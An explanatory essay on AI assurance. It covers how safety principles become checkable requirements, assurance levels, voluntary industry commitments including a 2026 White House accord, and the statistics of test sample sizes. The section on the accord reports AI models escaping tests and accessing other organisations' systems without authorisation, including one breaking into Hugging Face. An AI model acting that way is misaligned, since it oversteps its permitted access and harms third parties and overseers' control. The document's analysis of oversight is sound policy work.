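# Turning AI safety principles into enforceable, checkable measures: independent assurance, stress testing and standardised benchmarks

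## The basic notions: principle, requirement, evidence and assurance

AI assurance means checking a claim about an AI system, or about the company behind it, and reporting the result so that other people can rely on it. *Introduction to AI assurance* (UK government, 2024) defines assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, product or organisation. For AI, this means assessing and reporting whether the system deserves trust. The term comes from accountancy, where an auditor who did not prepare a company's annual accounts examines the records behind them and signs an opinion.

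AI needs this kind of checking because governments and companies have made many promises about it that are too general to hold them to. The first intergovernmental standard on AI was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It set out five principles, one of which is that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), including security testing before release, partly by independent experts. In May 2024, 16 firms went further at a summit in Seoul. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*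 (2024), they agreed to publish how they assess risks and which risks they consider intolerable, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents that twelve developers published after the summit, and found that legislation now draws on them.

The Seoul pledge is more specific than the OECD principle because it has a trigger and an action, though each company writes its own trigger. Hedin and Curtis argue in *Strengthening the AI Operating Environment* (2023) that the earlier wave of work on AI principles produced many principles but failed to connect them to practice.

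### From principle to consequence

Seven steps lead from a promise to something an outsider can check. Suppose a company announces that its assistant "will not give users dangerous medical advice". The table shows each step for that promise, using invented figures.

| Link | In the example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: a general statement of what AI or its makers should be like | "Our assistant will not give users dangerous medical advice" | Nobody has promised anything |
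| Requirement: a statement specific enough to show that a named party met or broke it | The company will not release a version that recommends a harmful drug dose in more than 1 of 1,000 test answers | "Dangerous" means whatever the company later decides it meant |
| Criteria: the written yardstick for judging the evidence | A scoring guide by doctors: which doses are harmful, for which patients, and how to mark a vague answer | Two assessors mark the same answer differently and neither is wrong |
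| Test or inspection: the act of looking | An assessor puts 5,000 patients' questions to the release version | The public has only the company's word |
| Evidence: what the looking produces | The saved answers, their marks and the exact version tested | Nobody can recheck the result |
| Finding: the evidence judged against the criteria | A signed statement that the company met the requirement, or did not | Readers get a heap of transcripts and draw their own conclusions |
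| Consequence: what then happens to the company | The company holds back the release, or a hospital cancels its contract | The company fails and carries on |

A break at the last link, unlike the others, would in theory still allow an outsider to establish that the company had failed. But a company that loses nothing by failing has little reason to give the outsider access, so in practice the checking tends to stop as well.

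ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies use for testing and certification, defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, detailed or general. "Systems should be safe" would meet this definition, but it is too vague to help an assessor much. The table therefore uses a stricter sense, in which a requirement must name a party and include a way to show a breach.

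Criteria are where most of the difficulty sits, and accountants have a worked-out account of them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that auditors use across much of the world. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and it sets five tests for criteria:

- relevance: they produce information that helps the people relying on it to decide;
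- completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those people's decisions;
- reliability: different assessors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results;
- neutrality: they do not tilt the result;
- understandability: the people relying on the result can follow it.

A scoring guide is incomplete if it covers drug doses but ignores an answer that tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday. The standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations. It also warns that two sets of criteria can give different results for the same subject. For example, one assessor might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved, and another by repeat purchases. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), a post for the audit consultancy BABL AI, gives the example of a hiring system. An auditor can check whether it selects people from different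 groups at similar rates, within a stated tolerance, but cannot audit the bare claim that "the system is fair".

Evidence must be adequate in both quantity and quality, which the accounting standard calls sufficiency and appropriateness. For example, a test of five thousand English questions may provide enough evidence about a system's performance in English but none about its performance in Hindi.

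### Who does what in an assurance engagement

Assurance, in the accountants' sense, is a reasoned conclusion that rests on evidence and criteria and lets others rely on a claim. The IAASB defines an engagement of this kind by the roles in it:

- The **responsible party** answers for the thing under examination. Here that is the company that runs the assistant.
- The **measurer or evaluator** applies the criteria and produces a result. This could be the company's own test team or a clinical laboratory that it hires.
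- The **engaging party** commissions the work and agrees its terms. It could be the company, a hospital that wants to buy, or a legislature.
- The **practitioner** gathers evidence about the result and expresses a conclusion.
- The **intended users** make decisions on the strength of it: the hospital, an insurer, perhaps patients' groups.

One body may fill several of these roles, but the practitioner can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party can commission and pay for the work, as companies do when their accounts are audited. It can also be an intended user, but ordinarily not the only one, because assurance is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

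When the practitioner also does the measuring, the standard calls it a direct engagement. In an attestation engagement, another party does the measuring and the practitioner examines the result. One report on the medical assistant might come from a firm that asked it the 5,000 questions, and another from a firm that reviewed how the company's staff had asked them. Anyone relying on a report should find out which kind of engagement produced it.

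The practitioner vouches for the claim, which may be unfavourable to the company. If the company reports that its assistant recommends a harmful dose in 9 of 1,000 answers, and that figure is right, the practitioner can give the figure a clean conclusion even though the assistant does not meet the requirement in the table.

Some work resembles assurance but does not qualify as assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner settle the steps in advance, and the practitioner reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A laboratory that runs twenty prompts from a company's list and returns the answers is doing something similar. Consulting is also separate, since it generally serves only the client. The UK government draws a similar line based on standards, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

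ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3000 for assurance of sustainability reports, one of the older standard's main subjects, for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). ISAE 3000 will stay in use for other non-financial subjects, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), and those would include AI.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

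A practitioner can aim for one of two levels of confidence. The levels differ in how much risk remains of approving a claim that is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to someone relying on it.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. The IAASB's model wording begins "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and states the conclusion as a double negative, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity failed to comply. The two conclusions sound alike to a layperson, but the strength of the second depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked. The standard therefore requires the practitioner to summarise the work and state that the assurance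 is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

For the medical assistant, limited assurance might mean interviewing the test team, reading its summary scores and re-marking fifty answers. Reasonable assurance might mean re-marking a large sample, rerunning many of the questions and examining the filter that is supposed to block dosage advice. If the conclusion relies on that filter, the practitioner needs evidence of its operating effectiveness (whether it worked in practice over the period), which a good design document cannot provide.

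Neither level of assurance is defined by a number. Limited assurance ranges from just above trivial to just below reasonable, and the practitioner judges where in that range a given job should fall. Reasonable assurance is still well short of certainty, because practitioners test samples, use judgement and rely mostly on evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. It also concerns the past, so the standard suggests warning readers that controls which worked last year may stop working when conditions change. This warning matters more for a product that its maker updates every few weeks than for a set of accounts.

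Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, the lower level. A practitioner also cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through an engagement because they failed to find enough evidence.

A conclusion that is not clean takes one of three forms. In a qualified conclusion, the practitioner accepts the claim "except for" a particular matter. In an adverse conclusion, the practitioner rejects it. A disclaimer means that the practitioner could not get enough evidence to form a view, perhaps because the company refused access to its records. A disclaimer leaves the claim as unchecked as it was before, though people easily mistake it for a mild pass or a mild fail.

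### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People in AI policy often use these four words interchangeably. The definitions below of the last three follow ISO/IEC. The nearest term to "evaluation" in that vocabulary is "testing", which means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure.

| Term | Meaning | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring how a system behaves | A laboratory finds harmful doses in 3 of 5,000 answers |
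| Audit | Gathering information and judging objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor compares a year of release records with the company's rule that doctors review every version, and finds two versions that skipped the review |
| Certification | A formal statement by a third party that the requirements have been met | An outside body issues a certificate for the company's review process, and can suspend or withdraw it |
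| Accreditation | A formal statement that a checking body is competent, impartial and consistent | A national accreditation body recognises the certifier |

An evaluation can consist of just a number, without a judgement of whether that number is good enough. An audit needs requirements that exist before the auditor starts. Accreditation applies only to whoever does the checking, so a company that advertises an "accredited" assistant has misused the word. A certificate alone gives its reader no contractual or legal guarantee.

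Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own system, as when its safety team tests the assistant. In a second-party check, the assessor has a user's interest in the system, like a hospital trying the assistant before buying it. In a third-party check, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, like a laboratory that neither sells the assistant nor plans to use it.

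ISO/IEC classes a check by an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant works on the maker's behalf and under its control. It lists regulators enforcing consumer protection law as examples of second parties, because they represent users. In looser usage a regulator is a third party, because it neither made nor bought the product. The label matters little as long as one asks who controls the assessor and what the assessor stands to gain. ISO/IEC separates these questions by defining independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessment firm that hopes for next year's contract may be independent but not impartial.

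### Model, product and organisation

All of these checks can apply to three things in AI: the model, the product or the organisation. The model is the trained system itself. The product is what people use, which combines a model with its instructions, filters, data sources and screen. The organisation is the people and procedures that decide what to build and release. Research on auditing large language models, cited by Hedin and Curtis, divides audits in much the same way, into model, application and governance audits.

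Assessment results for a model, a product or an organisation do not carry over to the others. A product can supply an out-of-date drug table to a model that answers dosage questions well, or filter out nearly all the bad answers from a model that answers them badly. Companies can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Brown points out that a company with excellent governance paperwork can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that an audit of its management system would not catch this.

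The choice of scope can mislead even within one object. Where suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the IAASB allows assurance on that part, provided the report does not present it as covering the whole. It also suggests that the practitioner consider whether the entity is leaving out more significant programmes with worse results. For example, a company might commission assurance on its assistant's answers to adults in English when most of its users are teenagers writing in Portuguese.

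## Why voluntary principles are hard to enforce

Most promises about AI safety are voluntary. No law obliges a company to make them, and usually nobody can order the company to keep them. The argument that such promises are weak has five premises:

1. The wording is too vague for anyone to identify a breach.
2. Outsiders cannot see the facts that would reveal one.
3. Nobody has the job of checking.
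4. A breach costs the company little.
5. Competition rewards companies that cut corners.

A company can break its word more easily when its promises are vague, its work is secret, nobody checks compliance and the consequences of a breach are minor. Competition gives it a reason to do so. If competitive pressure is weak, managers may well keep a vague promise that nobody monitors, simply because they meant it.

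In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and that these had come to resemble the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a shared aim of protecting the patient's health, backed by a duty to the patient; standards of good conduct developed over a long time; tested methods for putting principles into practice; and a system of accountability in which doctors who violate the principles can lose their licence. Mittelstadt wanted stronger institutions to support AI principles, including licences for developers of high-risk AI.

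In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven short scenarios, on subjects such as user data and code quality. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between their decisions and those of participants who had not seen it. The evidence is modest because the choices were hypothetical, participants saw the code only once and were not trained in it, and a company's board may respond to a public pledge differently from a programmer reading a list of rules. Still, the result counts against the idea that making good principles available is enough to change behaviour.

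### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of any kind.) The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google) (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They signed after a run of incidents in which AI models escaped from tests. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

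The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the wording:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
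- **A dedicated team.** People inside the company check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- **Outside auditors.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

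Large companies already check their accounts in much this way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Laws and professional standards support each of those layers, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described it as a start. The signatories already followed several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, so signing may not have been a large step for them.

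The outside audit matters most to the public, but it is also the layer the accord leaves most undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain from strict rules about who can do them, but the gap is clear from the accord's wording.

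### Vague wording

The accord names a party and an action, so it is much more specific than a principle like "AI should be safe", but it lacks criteria. A signatory could hire the consultancy that designed its controls, which could spend a week reading policy documents and report that all is well. The four layers don't establish whether the signatory would then have broken its promise.

Some breaches of voluntary principles would be obvious. A company with no board committee, or no outside evaluator, has not done what it signed up to do. But a company can put these safeguards in place with little effort, and it is harder to check whether they are any good.

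In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the 2023 White House commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Sixteen companies had signed the commitments by July 2024. To score them, the team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two researchers had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), compared with roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments.

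"Protecting children" was among the vaguest principles. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have withheld the point under the same wording.

Wang and colleagues scored every company despite the vagueness of the commitments, but they used their own requirements, which the companies had never agreed to. Meta, for example, believed it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Both readings are defensible, and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

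### What outsiders can see

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and no company got full marks. The results varied even more between commitments:

| 2023 commitment | Average score across 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images, and tracing their origin | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
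| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which would still have been the highest score.

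The lowest score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to run a copy. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with no points, while the score table gives it all three points. Even in a careful study, it is hard to establish from public documents whether a single company protects its model weights.

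A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could score zero because it had no programme for detecting disloyal employees, or because it had one and did not disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so companies could stay silent on the others without breaking a promise. The scores can also be too high, as Meta's was on children. They are best read as a measure of what the public could confirm, which was very little on the security of model weights.

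Companies can fairly reply that publishing details of their security would help attackers. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, but observe that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. For example, a company can confirm that it limits access to its weights without naming the people who have it.

Outsiders sometimes learn what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed their own testing incidents. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, citing internal emails, that OpenAI executives had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Both kinds of disclosure depend on someone inside deciding to share information, and the public learned of the OpenAI staff's concerns too late for the warning to be useful.

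### Who checks

The White House set up no mechanism in 2023 to monitor what the companies did. The 2026 accord improves on this by calling for an outside assessor, but Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that it names no auditors, which leaves the choice to the company being examined. Eleven days before the signing, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, had asked that evaluators have full editorial control and that their pay not depend on their findings.

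The government is the obvious alternative to an auditor the company picks, and the United States has had a voluntary arrangement for government testing since the summer of 2026. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials met their 1 August deadline to write a framework for the reviews. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

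The administration briefed large technology companies on its AI vetting framework at a meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download. Semafor had pointed out that companies that weren't briefed would face an awkward choice of whether to opt into a process they had not seen.

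On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026), they argued that a confidential process would erode public trust in the oversight of AI. Sharing the rules only with the largest companies, they wrote, would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could let the large firms capture the regulator. They added that Congress needed to see the framework because it was working on its own AI rules.

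The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security. There is a good case for withholding the test questions, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. But the dispute is mainly about the standards and procedures, which that reason doesn't cover. While those stay secret, a company can announce that its model went through government review without the public knowing what the model had to do to pass, or whether it could have failed.

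In practice the public checking has fallen to academics and campaign groups, who can read only what companies choose to publish.

### What a breach costs

The pledge that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit is a good test of this premise because part of it required a specific action by a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company took it. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies had to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

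Several companies that pledged to publish AI safety policies by 10 February 2025 did not do so. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, graded all sixteen original signatories against that deadline. No company got more than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. These grades reflect one group's opinion of the documents, but some companies had published no policy at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey conducted after four more companies had joined the pledge, found twelve published policies, ten of them from the original sixteen. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) had not published one. The pledge set no penalty for failing to publish.

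Breaking a voluntary promise can still lead to legal penalties. US law bans deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be deceiving its customers. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, charged Facebook with breaking privacy promises it had made voluntarily. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Voluntary AI commitments create the same kind of public record, which is probably the best reply to the claim that companies can break them without penalty.

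The reply works only for statements specific enough to be false. A regulator could prove that "we have an independent outside auditor" misled a customer, but probably could not prove the same of "our controls are robust". The reply also requires a regulator willing to act. When Trump listed the agencies that would handle misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

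Companies may also face private lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, but the claim relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers, so a company that had never promised anything could face the same claim.

### Competition

In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described AI development as a race "being run without rules" and with no clear end. He said the technology industry had built a system that no one inside it controls or feels fully accountable for (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*). Microsoft sells AI, so Smith was describing an industry in which his own company competes. As a large company, Microsoft could also afford to comply with the regulation it is asking for more easily than a small rival could.

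What companies publish provides some evidence of the pressure. All sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. The OpenAI emails also suggest this pressure. Executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

Nvidia chief Huang put the opposite view at the White House, saying that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On this view, customers prefer safer products, so competition should reward care. The compliance scores give it some support. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which include the industry's fiercest competitors. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. If competition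 simply punished good behaviour, they would be expected to score lower than the others. But these six companies are also large and have staff to write safety documents, and several of the commitments suit their businesses better than Salesforce's, for example. The study cannot separate these explanations from the effect of competition.

Competition probably rewards developers only for the safety that customers can see. A hospital will notice if an assistant gives bad advice, but not if the developer skipped a security check before an internal test. And if a runaway model breaks into other people's systems, those people may not be customers.

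A joint pledge could ease the competitive pressure, since being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are careful too. But each signatory would need to know that the other five were keeping their word, and the accord has no public reporting they could use to check. It also leaves out some important competitors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

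### The case for voluntary measures

The main advantage of voluntary measures is speed. Meta disclosed its testing incident by early August 2026, and less than two months later it had signed a document with a clause on models that hack other systems. Congress remained at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete. Companies also know their products before anyone else does. Mbamalu and John (2026), who work at the American Civil Liberties Union, criticise the industry in *Companies Can’t Afford to Wait for Congress to Get it Right*, but they also argue that lawmakers tend to respond after harm occurs and that executives are best placed to anticipate threats from their own products.

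Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before anyone knows which work, and use the same methods in several countries. A law written in 2023 might have required tests that later models made useless. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, say there is so far little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better.

Some promises have also become law. The 2023 signatories agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and tools for detecting it, and in 2024 California passed a law requiring both from large providers. In 2025 another California law required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies had promised to do in Seoul. In each case companies had already tried the practice, which made it harder to argue that it was impossible. It probably also helped that the promises were concrete, since a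 legislature can turn "publish a framework" into a duty without much rewriting.

A pledge can also serve as a reason not to legislate. Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and the White House adviser David Sacks treated the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, while those that signed in 2026 agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

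## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

The principle "Our assistant will not give users dangerous medical advice" is much harder to turn into a duty than "publish a framework". Someone has to decide which advice is dangerous, how to look for it, how much is too much, and what happens when a test finds it.

### Writing the specification

The first step is to specify the harm, the system and the setting. "Dangerous advice" could mean recommending an overdose, missing a stroke or replying carelessly to someone who is suicidal, and each needs its own test. The system tested should be the product that patients will use, not the model alone. The setting includes who asks and who else sees the answer, because a wrong dose is less likely to harm the patient if a pharmacist reads it first.

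The next step is to choose a property that an assessor can observe, since nobody can observe safety directly. For example, a doctor can read an answer and mark whether it recommends too high a dose for the patient described. The chosen property may cover only part of the harm. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, which a company that sells AI testing wrote about its own method, describes a legal research assistant whose answers stuck closely to the documents it retrieved, but which often failed to retrieve the most relevant ones. The assistant would have met a requirement that measured only faithfulness to the retrieved documents.

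Medical advice has the same problem on a larger scale. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) built a test from 100 real consultations in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on whether the benefit outweighed the harm and how severe the harm could be. The researchers then scored 24 AI systems on what the systems recommended and left out. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The example requirement used so far counts only harmful drug doses, so it would miss nearly all of these omissions.

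The third step sets the measure, the threshold and the test procedure. The measure might be the share of answers that two doctors mark as harmful. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the procedure use a fixed model, prompt and set of tools, a controlled environment and repeated runs. Without these controls, nobody can tell whether a different score is due to a change in the system.

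The threshold is the hardest of these to justify. In the protocol in *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for evaluating AI inside companies, the business owner, the model owner, the risk department and the head of evaluation first describe the concrete harm of failing on each measure. They then decide at what level the remaining risk becomes unacceptable, given the human review already in place. They do this before anyone sees results, so they can't set the threshold just below the score the system got. All of these participants would normally work for the company, so a hospital using this protocol should probably add a patient.

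A limit has to take account of how systems perform. The systems that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. None of them would have met a limit of 0.1%, though the cases were hard and the definition of error was broad.

Last comes the decision rule. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends tying test results to specific actions, such as blocking a release or starting an incident response, and assigning responsibility for designing, running and reviewing the tests. A finished requirement might read as follows (the details are invented):

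> Before each release to adult patients, an outside laboratory tests the exact version to be released on 5,000 questions drawn at random from the previous month's questions about medicines. Two doctors mark every answer against a published guide, and a third settles disagreements. If more than one answer recommends a harmful dose or omits an urgent warning, the hospital's medical director blocks the release.

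### How many clean answers are enough

The limit of one bad answer in 5,000 is stricter than the failure rate the company wants to show, which is below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, because a sample can by chance contain fewer bad answers than the true rate would predict.

Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none are seen, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

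About 300 trials without a failure therefore support "below 1%", and about 3,000 support "below 0.1%". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995. The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails at least 0.1% of the time would complete 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system is safe.

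Failures loosen the bound quickly. For a test of 5,000 answers, the same reasoning gives:

| Harmful answers found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Supports "below 0.1%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.095% | Yes, barely |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.126% | No |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.155% | No |

The wording of a requirement affects how many failures it allows. In a test of 5,000 answers, "no more than 1 in 1,000 test answers" allows five failures, while "evidence at the 95% level that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000" allows one.

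The stricter wording can fail good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the maximum allowed rate, would produce two or more failures in 5,000 answers about 71% of the time, and so fail the test. A test with 20,000 questions would allow up to 12 failures, and the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time. A company confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

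The 95% level is a convention, and Kaur shows how to replace it with a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evidence must then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% to that standard takes 9,204 trials without a failure.

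A product that must meet several requirements also needs more trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends dividing the permitted chance of error among the requirements. With five requirements, each would get 1% instead of 5% and would need about 4,600 clean trials to support a claim of "below 0.1%".

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that questions are independent. But test writers often produce questions by varying a few templates, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 questions provide about as much information as 880 independent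 ones. A run with no failures would then support a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 0.34%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation always makes the system look better than the evidence supports.

Even the number of trials can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of responses that were harmful is more relevant to users, but as Kaur points out, nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

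The questions must also resemble those that real users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the sets were meant to contain attacks, but a system with a clean score on them could still fail often in ordinary use. Wording matters too, since every system that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when doctors changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

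The doctors marking the answers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of the harmful answers, 3,000 trials in which they find none support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.2%, not below 0.1%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. A user who wants to know the lethal dose of a drug can rephrase the question 50 times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 5%. A real attacker learns from each refusal, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

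Even if all these assumptions hold, a low failure rate can mean many failures. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. If each asked one question and 0.1% of the answers were harmful (a rate invented for illustration), at least 40,000 people a day would get a harmful answer. A hospital whose patients ask 2,000 questions a day would have two harmful answers at the same rate. A sensible way to set the threshold is to decide how many failures a day would be tolerable and divide by the expected number of questions. For ChatGPT, tolerating 40 failures a day would mean a threshold of about one in a million, which would take about three million trials without a failure to support.

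Few assessors could afford to have doctors mark three million answers. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a single harm would not double the odds that a model's rate of harm is acceptable rather than twice the acceptable rate. Assurance about very rare and catastrophic harms therefore requires evidence beyond test scores.

### Outcome and process requirements

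An outcome requirement limits what the system does, for example by requiring a failure rate below 0.1%. A process requirement obliges the company to do something, such as carry out and document a risk review before each release.

Outcome requirements are closer to what patients care about, and they leave the company free to choose its methods. But they cover only the harms someone thought to test for, and only under the conditions of the test. An assessor also can't check them until there is a working system to measure.

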